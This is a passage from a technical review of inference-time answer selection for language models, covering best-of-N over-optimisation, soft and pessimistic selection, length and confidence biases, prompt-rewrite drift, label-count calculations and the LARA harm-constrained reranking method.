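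Soft best-of-n mainly helps when n is already too large. With 32 answers and the best value of λ, it achieves a true quality of about 0.6 in the same example, compared with 0.18 for ordinary best-of-32. But ordinary best-of-4 does slightly better with an eighth of the answers, so when compute is limited, the obvious remedy for excessive selection is to generate fewer answers.

Adding random noise to the selection has a similar effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses such a method, designed for privacy, assuming that score errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_r. As n grows, the average error of the answer best-of-n returns grows without limit. With noise of scale σ, it levels off at σ_r²/σ, which is also the limit for soft best-of-n with λ = 1/σ. If σ_r and σ are both 1, the average error never exceeds 1. However, the returned answer then outscores a newly sampled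 one at most 76% of the time, while for best-of-n that rate approaches 100%.

### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting for any of the three methods from a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a trusted score:

1. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
2. For a trial setting, estimate how fast the average true reward would change if selection became slightly harder.
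3. Adjust the setting until this rate of change is zero, using a standard root-finding method.
4. For best-of-n, round the result to a whole number.

For best-of-n, the rate of change is zero when

average of [true reward × (1/n + log u)] = 0,

where the average is over the answers that best-of-n would return. The term in round brackets is positive for percentiles above e^(−1/n) and negative below. At n = 4, that point is 0.78, so a slightly larger n would return answers above the 78th percentile more often and answers below it less often. At the threshold, the gains and losses balance. In the percentile example they balance at n = 3.94, which HedgeTune would round to 4.

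The user runs HedgeTune once, before deployment, and needs no access to the response model beyond the scored answers. The trusted scores are harder to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a strong language model used as a judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every query. If that judge has the same weakness as the proxy, such as a bias toward long answers, HedgeTune will set the threshold too high.

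In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They used one reward model's scores as the true reward and gave the proxy the same scores, but reversed the order of the top summaries. When they reversed the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

A second test used proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, in some cases with 25% of the labels corrupted. An established reward model, AlpacaRM, served as the true reward, and each of the 800 prompts had 12,600 answers. In the runs where over-optimisation occurred, tuning any of the three methods kept true reward at its peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy's score. Over-optimisation occurred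 even with reward models of 8 billion parameters on benchmarks with checkable answers, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

Trusted labels can also help combine several scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the response model's temperature and weights each scorer. The user tunes the weights on a small set of answers with trusted labels. Calibrating the weights reduced over-optimisation on visual questions and maths problems. The correlation between the scorers' errors matters a great deal, since two scorers that overrate the same answers can't correct each other.

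### What rare answers do to best-of-N

Huang and colleagues ask how good any selection method can be with an imperfect reward model. They compare it with an ideal selector that returns only good answers, and call the difference in average true reward the regret. The regret depends partly on the reward model's mean squared error ε², measured on the response model's ordinary answers. It also depends on how rarely the response model writes what the ideal selector would return, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

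C = average of (probability that the ideal selector returns an answer ÷ probability that the response model writes it).

The average is over the ideal selector's answers. If one answer in 100 is good and the ideal selector picks among the good ones in their usual proportions, the coefficient C is 100. A high C therefore means poor coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no selection method can do better than

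regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²),

that is, a quarter of the square root of coverage times squared reward error. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error ε is 0.1. The bound is 0.1 if one answer in 16 is good and 0.25 if one in 100 is. For every selection method, some combination of true reward and reward model with these values causes at least that much regret. A particular reward model may do much better.

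For best-of-N, they prove an upper limit that, leaving out constant factors, is

regret ≤ R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises because a larger sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

A reward model can have a low average error and still be completely wrong about rare answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score, and all the other scores are accurate. The mean squared error is 0.001. A worthless answer is selected whenever the sample contains one, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 answers, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

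Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3). If the typical error ε is eight times as large, the best N is about a quarter as large. Even at the best N, the guaranteed regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the lower limit for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some problems, no choice of N can close this gap.

Answers that are simply right or wrong are an exception. For these, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. The best N depends mostly on how rare correct answers are, and only logarithmically on the size of the error.

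### Limiting how often any answer can win

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which is based on rejection sampling:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β, a number that the user sets.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, score − λ)/β.
4. Go through the answers in turn and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first accepted answer.

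In theory, the last step needs a fresh set of answers, which would double the compute, but the experiments reused the earlier ones. The table shows how β affects the choice among four answers.

| Score | Chance of selection with β = 0.1 | Chance of selection with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87.5% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 12.5% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The weights grow linearly with the score, which limits the advantage any answer can gain. With β = 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.55, as in the table, an answer with the maximum score of 1 has a weight of 4.5, so the method can return it at most about 4.5 times as often as the response model writes it. The overrated answer that appears once in 1,000 tries would be returned less than 0.5% of the time, however large N is. Soft best-of-n has a much looser limit because its weights grow exponentially with the score.

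With the best β, InferenceTimePessimism matches the lower limit for all methods, up to a constant factor. Choosing that β requires knowing both C and ε, which users rarely do, so in practice they have to find it by testing. For any fixed β, though, extra answers can't push the guaranteed quality below a certain level, as they can with best-of-N.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using answers from Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K compared with a single answer, with margins of error of about one point.

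| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Selecting among 8,192 answers made answers worse only with the smallest reward model. Many of the differences on MATH and MMLU, a multi-subject test, were too small to be statistically significant. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

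In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better in those experiments, either in quality or in the number of answers it needed. Block also worked on the earlier paper. Sriraman and Block attribute the mismatch between theory and practice to the measures used. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks. And if people only compare answers, a numerical true reward may not exist.

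They therefore measure a reward model's error by the share of answer pairs it misranks, and a method's quality by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats a fresh one. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than their own alternative. Average reward is the better guide where a few answers could do serious harm, because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy reply and a dangerous one as the same loss.

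Sriraman and Block agree that too large an N still lowers quality. Their alternative penalizes selection that makes some answers more than M times as likely as under the response model, and they prove that its performance doesn't decline as N grows.

A simple way to keep every answer within such a limit is to return a random answer from the top 1/M by score. In the percentile example, a user could do this by accepting the first answer above the 69th percentile, which makes M about 3.2 and takes about 3.2 answers on average. The average true quality is then 0.69, compared with 0.62 for best-of-4. Raising the threshold to the 90th percentile, the optimum in the earlier stopping example, makes half of the accepted answers worthless and lowers the average quality to 0.46, hardly better than a single answer.

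### Penalising unusual answers

A limit on the whole distribution treats all rare answers alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative because it also holds back unusual answers that are better than typical ones. They note that Huang and colleagues' method rarely beat a well-tuned best-of-N. Their own method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers instead of limiting the whole distribution.

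Caution uses the reward model's hidden state, taken from one of its intermediate layers. A second, smaller network learns to predict this hidden state from the prompt and answer. It trains only on ordinary answers from the response model, so its predictions should be accurate for typical answers and poor for strange ones. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²,

and the user returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model.

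Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the response model and OASST as the reward model, drawing up to N = 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, so MATH-500 tested it on harder maths and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, tested it on a new subject. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

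| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

With caution, accuracy on GSM8K fell 1.5 points from its peak instead of almost eight, but accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell 7.5 points. The best results on both unfamiliar datasets came from leaving out the reward model and using the penalty alone to pick the most typical answer. The penalty is a heuristic reward in the wide sense, since it measures familiarity and needs no quality labels. At N = 512, it did far better on BigBench-Hard than the trained reward model.

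Two of the paper's examples show what the caution penalty detects. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about three people's laundry first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer about a pet shop's hamsters and guinea pigs moved from 976th to first. The laundry answer also left out the final line that the instructions required, so a format check, which takes almost no compute, would have removed it too. Before training a second network, it makes sense to count how many of the overrated answers break a simple rule.

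Larger versions of the predictor predicted the hidden states better but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, apparently because they could also predict unusual answers. Replacing the reward model's hidden state with the output of a random network, a standard way to detect novelty, also worked much worse. Its best result at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test.

Caution is still partly open to the criticism that Yu and colleagues make of distribution-wide limits, because a brilliant but unconventional answer could also have a high prediction error. This matters little for school maths, where a typical answer is often correct, but for creative writing, choosing the most typical of 512 drafts could defeat the purpose of generating so many.

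### Larger errors and smaller budgets

The percentile example shows how quickly the safe number of answers falls as a score gets worse. Only the share of top-scoring answers that are worthless changes in the table.

| Worthless share at the top | Best n | True quality at that n | Worse than one unscored answer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0.81 | 69 answers |
| 5% | 4 | 0.62 | 14 answers |
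| 20% | 2 | 0.34 | 3 answers |

The best n is roughly one divided by the square root of the share of worthless answers, so quadrupling that share halves the best n. This complicates the earlier trade-off between scoring a few answers accurately and scoring many with a method that takes little compute. A normal scorer with a correlation of 0.4 needed 95 answers to match a better scorer with eight. If even 1% of answers are worthless but get the highest scores from the weaker scorer, choosing from 95 answers could give a worse result than generating just one.

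A small budget gives some protection, because selecting from only four answers can't do much harm unless the score is a very poor measure of quality. Most of the damage in these experiments occurred with hundreds or thousands of answers, which few paying customers would buy. At DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's price for maths answers in the SELF-POT tests, 512 answers would cost about $26 per problem.

This protection disappears when the candidates themselves are cheap. HIA's filter picks one of 128 rewrites by predicted score, which is strong selection on a cheap proxy even though the user pays for only one answer. If the predictor greatly overrated 5% of rewrites, one of them would almost certainly win. The damage would usually be limited, since the response model still writes an ordinary answer to whichever rewrite wins, but a rewrite that has drifted from the user's request could spoil the answer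 completely. (HIA's loss to random filtering at large K is a separate matter, because keeping more rewrites means selecting less hard.)

Guided decoding can also select very hard with modest compute, because small changes at each token add up over hundreds of tokens. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested this with ARGS, a reward-guided decoding method. ARGS showed no sign of over-optimisation at a reward weight of 0.5. At higher weights, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 judged the output at least as good as the comparison less than 40% of the time. A sufficiently tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this. Keeping the weight low instead leaves more of the response model's own biases in the output, including those that conflict with what users want.

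Users can check for over-optimisation by collecting trusted labels for the answers that selection would return. Labelling random answers is less efficient, because a random set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none from the top 5% by reward, where over-optimisation usually appears. For each test prompt, one batch of 32 answers is enough to find the highest-scoring answer among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which requires at most six labels. If average quality peaks at 4, the user should generate only 4 answers per prompt.

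## When the cheap score measures the wrong thing

Drawing fewer answers limits the damage from over-optimisation, but it can't fix mis-specification, where the score measures the wrong thing. If users want short answers and the score favours long ones, quality falls even when the program chooses between only two answers.

### A test with two answers

The labelled winners used to detect over-optimisation also show which of the two faults is present. If quality is already lower with two answers to choose from than with one, the score itself is wrong. If quality rises and then falls as answers are added, selection is too strong, and the remedy is to stop at the hacking threshold.

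Two answers are enough to show whether the score points the right way. Let q be an answer's true quality and u the percentile of its score. The best of two answers has density 2u, so

quality of the best of two − quality of one answer = average of q × (2u − 1) = 2 × covariance of q and u.

Best-of-two therefore helps exactly when true quality and score percentile are positively correlated.

The faults differ partly in degree. In the earlier percentile example, where the highest-scoring answers are worthless, best-of-two is worse than a single answer when more than 25% of answers are worthless. With a smaller share, quality rises and then falls as more answers are sampled.

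For majority voting, this test needs three answers, because a vote between two with ties split at random is as accurate as a single answer. A score can pass the test and still make answers less accurate for many users. Suppose a length rule adds eight points of accuracy on how-to questions and removes four on yes-or-no questions. If the two kinds are equally common, average accuracy rises by two points despite the loss on yes-or-no questions.

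### Length in place of helpfulness

Length is the best-known stand-in for helpfulness. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning on three tasks. One version used a trained reward model, and another rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was longer than the starting model's usual answers. They also tried drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest. The table shows how often simulated annotators preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

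| Task | Trained with a reward model | Trained on length only | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to general questions) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training with a reward model. Picking the longest of N answers clearly helped only on technical questions, even though the answers it picked on the other two tasks were longer than those from length-only training. So the training result doesn't mean that length is a good score for best-of-N. The annotators were language models and may have been biased towards long answers.

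When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, grouped into 20-token ranges, 2% of the reward increase remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found length bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, while position bias, an effect of the order in which the judge sees the answers, had almost disappeared. Only three of the cheaper decision models had length bias, but eight had position bias, so switching to a cheaper judge can replace one bias with another.

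One fix is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, since caveats add words.

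They also re-tested two published length corrections under best-of-N with five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, one correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had been in. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so the overall correlation did not reveal the problem. On GSM8K, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points.

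Rewarding short answers may also reward flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They found that replies taking the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt.

### Repeated mistakes and confident mistakes

Voting amplifies common mistakes, and a confidence score can do the same. If a weak model usually answers "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, a vote will probably pick Sydney. A confidence score probably will too, because the model gives that answer the higher probability.

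On hard questions, a model's answers can agree closely and still often be wrong. Ding (2026) analysed runs with 50 answers per question in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the same problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy can still rise if the gains on the other problems are larger.

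When models reason before answering, their wrong answers are more often the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 30%. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and the chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, it rose from 38% to 51%.

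Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. As a result, voting on the MATH problems removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. Voting is still useful on average, but the errors it leaves are harder to detect by drawing more answers.

The relationship between confidence and correctness can even reverse. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability indicated a correct answer with reasoning off and an error with reasoning on. Althoubi also used confidence to weight votes in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. None beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. These results agree with SCATR's finding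 that most token-probability measures were little better than chance.

Asking a model to rate its own answer adds another error, overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The four ratings should total 100%, but they totaled 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer and 135% to 243% when it presented the option as the user's. Raising every candidate's score equally wouldn't change the ranking, but it would let too many candidates pass a fixed acceptance threshold.

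### Labels from a narrow source

A trained score can be accurate on its own labels and still measure something other than the intended trait. For HIA's political scores, Nakamura and colleagues took texts from three subreddits, one for each ideology, and trained the reference models on pairs from different subreddits. The models learned to tell the communities apart, and communities differ in favourite topics, slang and tone as well as political views. If members of one subreddit often discuss hunting, a neutral answer about hunting licences could get a high score for that subreddit's ideology.

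The levels are also doubtful. HIA's instructions to the prompt optimizer define level 0 as apolitical and level 5 as very political. But the labels record only which subreddit a text came from, and nobody marked any text as apolitical. After the rescaling, an answer's level depends only on how it ranks among the texts used for that step. If nearly all of those texts were political, a mildly political one could get level 0.

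Fixing this would take a few hundred answers from the response model itself, rated for political slant by people with different views, rather than more Reddit data.

### Rewrites that change the question

Unlike ordinary best-of-N, prompt rewriting risks changing what the user asked for. In an example from *WeFair* (2026), a study of query rewriting for short-video search, a user searches for "crepe cake", and their recent searches suggest an interest in videos of people eating. Adding "eating videos" makes the request clearer, but adding "how to make" changes it to a different request on the same topic.

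As formally defined, HIA scores each answer together with the rewritten prompt, so an answer that fits the rewrite can score well even if the rewrite no longer matches the user's request. Suppose a user asks "How do I cancel my gym membership?" and the program scores helpfulness from 0 to 4 (the scores are invented).

| Rewritten prompt | Score against the rewrite | Score against the original |
|---|---|---|
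| "How do I cancel my gym membership? Explain each step." | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| "Explain how gym memberships work, from joining to cancelling." | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The second rewrite leads to a thorough guide with two sentences about cancelling. This guide wins when the reference model is given the rewrite, but loses when it is given the original prompt. HIA's pseudo-code scores against the original prompt, which takes no extra compute.

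This fix may not be enough for HIA's own attributes, because Nakamura and colleagues chose style attributes that depend little on the subject of the text. A clear, well-organised answer to the wrong question could still score high on coherence, whether it is scored against the original prompt or the rewritten one. Helpfulness and correctness would be more likely to expose the drift, but HIA doesn't score them. The response-blind filter can't detect drift either, because it never receives the original prompt. HIA needs a separate check that each rewrite keeps the original question. For finished answers, that check could compare the instruction FLIP infers with the user's original wording.

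Rewriting can worsen results for many queries. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) measured this effect in document search on a set of finance questions. Rewrites that had to preserve technical terms worsened results for 23.6% of queries, and rewrites that were free to expand the query worsened them for 42.4%.

*POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious rewriter for small models. It leaves well-written prompts alone. Otherwise it may correct errors, rephrase the prompt or add a few facts, and it rejects any edit that differs too much in wording, exceeds a length cap or loses names, numbers or quotations. If every edit fails, the response model gets the original prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on three sets of questions rose from 63.7% to 66.0%. Three methods that search for better prompts lowered it to between 48.8% and 59.8%, though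 each had to use the same small model as its optimizer. A limit on wording could still let through an unwanted edit such as "How to make crepe cake", which keeps both of the user's words and adds only three.

Rewriting can also help a great deal. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) rewrote prompts from real conversations in which the user was dissatisfied with the reply. With GPT-4o as both rewriter and response model, the judge preferred the answer to the rewritten prompt 79.6% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in both roles, the figure was only 36.5%. The judge's input included the earlier conversation, but it also paired each answer with the prompt that produced it, so some of the wins may come from answers that fit their rewrites better than they fit the user's request.

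### Checking a score before relying on it

A calibration set can expose most of these faults before a score reaches users.

1. **Label real answers.** Take prompts that users have actually sent, draw answers from the response model in use, and have people rate them without seeing the cheap score. The raters should see the user's original prompt, not a rewrite.

2. **Measure rank agreement within each prompt.** Compute the rank correlation between score and label separately for each prompt, then average. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows why with GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts. The correlation between its scores and the reference labels was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 within prompts. When the judge chose the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.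 It gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs, so it's worth counting ties as well.

3. **Plot true quality against the number of answers.** Label the winners among the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers to each prompt, and apply the two-answer test.

4. **Compare answers of similar length.** If the score's accuracy drops sharply on pairs of nearly equal length, it was mostly measuring length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure of length bias: accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. A score that is right on 85% of the former and 55% of the latter has a bias of 30 points, even though it is right 70% of the time on an equal mix.

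5. **Split the results by user group and topic.** A score based on word overlap may work for English requests and fail for everyone who writes in another language.

6. **Use a judge unrelated to the score.** If a language model supplies some of the labels, it should come from a different developer than the scorer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from one developer, or with the same architecture, more often give the same wrong answer. More accurate models also share more errors, so a strong judge from another company isn't fully independent. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a test in which about 96% of language-model verdicts repeated a decision model's most confident errors. Some human labels are therefore necessary.

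7. **Repeat the check when the response model changes.** Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction to a reward model can succeed with one response model and fail with another, even if every test on a fixed set of answers gives identical results. They recommend testing with at least two response models from different families. Switching reasoning on also counts as a change, as Althoubi's reversed confidence measure shows.

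If the judge gives many answers the same score, asking it to compare them directly may help. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs of answers, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Each choice was between only two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful one. With four answers, comparing every pair would take six calls to the judge, instead of the four needed to score each answer separately.

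### How many labels it takes

Suppose each answer is right or wrong, and the user wants to know whether selection beats a plain single answer by five points. It is most efficient to test both on the same prompts, because only the prompts where one is right and the other wrong provide evidence. Let D be the share of such prompts and d the difference to detect. The number of prompts needed is roughly

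n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If selection corrects the answer on 10% of prompts and spoils it on 5%, D is 0.15 and d is 0.05, so

n = 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025 ≈ 463 prompts.

That takes at most 926 labels. With best-of-four it takes about 810, because the plain answer is also the winner about a quarter of the time, and then one label covers both. At $1 per label, the check costs about $800.

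If the two methods disagree on 30% of prompts, the number of prompts needed rises to about 930. If their accuracies are 70% and 75%, testing them on separate sets of prompts would take about 1,250 prompts per method. Detecting a ten-point difference takes only about 110 prompts when the methods disagree on 15% of them, so a small pilot can find only serious faults.

These numbers count prompts, because several answers to one prompt don't provide independent evidence. One test in Ding's work was too small. It repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, using 20 answers to each of 48 questions. The estimated difference in how well agreement tracked correctness was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.26. Each user group also needs its own count, so checking five groups would take about 2,300 prompts for five-point differences or about 550 for ten-point ones.

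### Combining scores

Averaging several scores reduces their errors only as far as those errors differ. For voters whose errors have correlation γ, *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent voters that n of them are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ).

The same formula applies to an average of n scores with equally large errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores reduces error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and averaging more can never do better than two independent ones. A length rule and a test of whether the code runs probably make different mistakes, so they may combine better than two reward models trained on the same preference data.

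Voting among different models can also fail when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that voting across models works better when their errors are less correlated, but agreement can't reveal when they all give the same wrong answer.

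### Setting a limit with a second score

Sometimes a score omits something, such as safety. A weighted sum of two scores can include it, but somebody has to choose the weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, a method that calculates the weight from a limit. The user has a helpfulness reward r and a harm score c, and sets a maximum for the average of c.

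1. Draw several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set, and compute r and c for each answer.
2. For a trial multiplier λ, weight each answer by e^((r − λc)/β), where a smaller β means stronger selection. Compute the weighted average cost for each prompt, then average over the prompts.
3. Raise λ if this average is above the limit and lower it if it is below, until the two match. If the average is within the limit at λ = 0, keep λ at zero.
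4. Score new answers with r − λc.

The search is simple because the average cost never rises as λ increases. An invented example with three answers to a risky question shows what λ does:

| Answer | r | c | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but dangerous | 2.0 | 3 | **2.0** | 0.2 | −4.0 |
| Useful and safe | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | **2.5** |

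With no multiplier the dangerous answer wins, and with too large a multiplier the refusal does.

The paper describes the calculation as exact for reranking finished answers, but the proof covers only a distribution that weights answers as in step 2. Soft best-of-n approaches that distribution as n grows. Ordinary best-of-N always picks the top-scoring answer, so its average cost can differ. A user can avoid this gap by running ordinary best-of-N on the calibration answers for each trial λ, because the cost of the answer it picks also can't rise as λ increases. For token-level steering, LARA is only approximate, because an exact version would have to average over every possible continuation of each token.

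The experiments used two 3-billion-parameter response models, with a reward model and a cost model trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. For the Llama model, the calibration gave λ = 0.6. On the test set, best-of-N with a smaller λ exceeded the cost limit, and a larger λ reduced helpfulness more than the limit required.

Separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models scored the Llama responses on 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-N with λ = 0.6 had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the response model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as safe, but Safe RLHF did better overall. Both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF retrain the model. Token-level steering with LARA was less helpful than the starting model.

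GPT-4o-mini, the more independent judge, gave a less favourable result. Its ratings of the best-of-N answers hardly changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the 7-billion-parameter models. That is plausible, but those models come from the group that created BeaverTails and may miss the same problems as LARA's own scores. Human ratings would be needed to show how much safer the answers were.

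The paper also proves a bound on the error in λ that shrinks with more prompts and more answers per prompt. But the constants in the bound are very large. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 2 and β is 1, getting one term of the bound below 0.1 would take hundreds of billions of answers per prompt. The evidence that a small calibration set is enough therefore comes from the experiments. If new prompts are riskier than the calibration prompts, λ may be too low. The paper suggests resampling the calibration set many times and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, but it doesn't analyse this precaution.

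LARA limits the average harm score, c, so it allows occasional very harmful answers. With a limit of zero, 99 answers scoring −1 would offset one scoring 50. Where a single bad answer is unacceptable, a program should reject every answer above a fixed harm score before ranking the rest. LARA could also limit drift from the user's request if c measured drift instead of harm, but the paper reports tests only for harm.

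### Falling back to a plain answer

If a score fails the two-answer test for some kind of request, the simplest fix is to stop using it there and return one ordinary answer to the original prompt, which also saves the compute the other candidates would use. This decision should be based on labelled results for that kind of request, because the score may not show when it is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, choosing the best number of votes for each problem with hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single answer. Rules that used agreement or entropy to decide when to fall back changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always voting among 64 answers.

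When the program rewrites prompts, it can include an answer to the original prompt among the K candidates and score them all against that prompt. It then uses an answer to a rewrite only if that answer outscores the plain one. The plain answer takes one of the K calls, so this doesn't work when K is 1. In that case, the program can send the original prompt unless the rewrite passes a drift check and its predicted improvement exceeds a margin set on the calibration set. A plain answer is also a sensible default when a judge returns nothing usable, a failure that led to the loss of many correct submissions in the SELF-POT tests.
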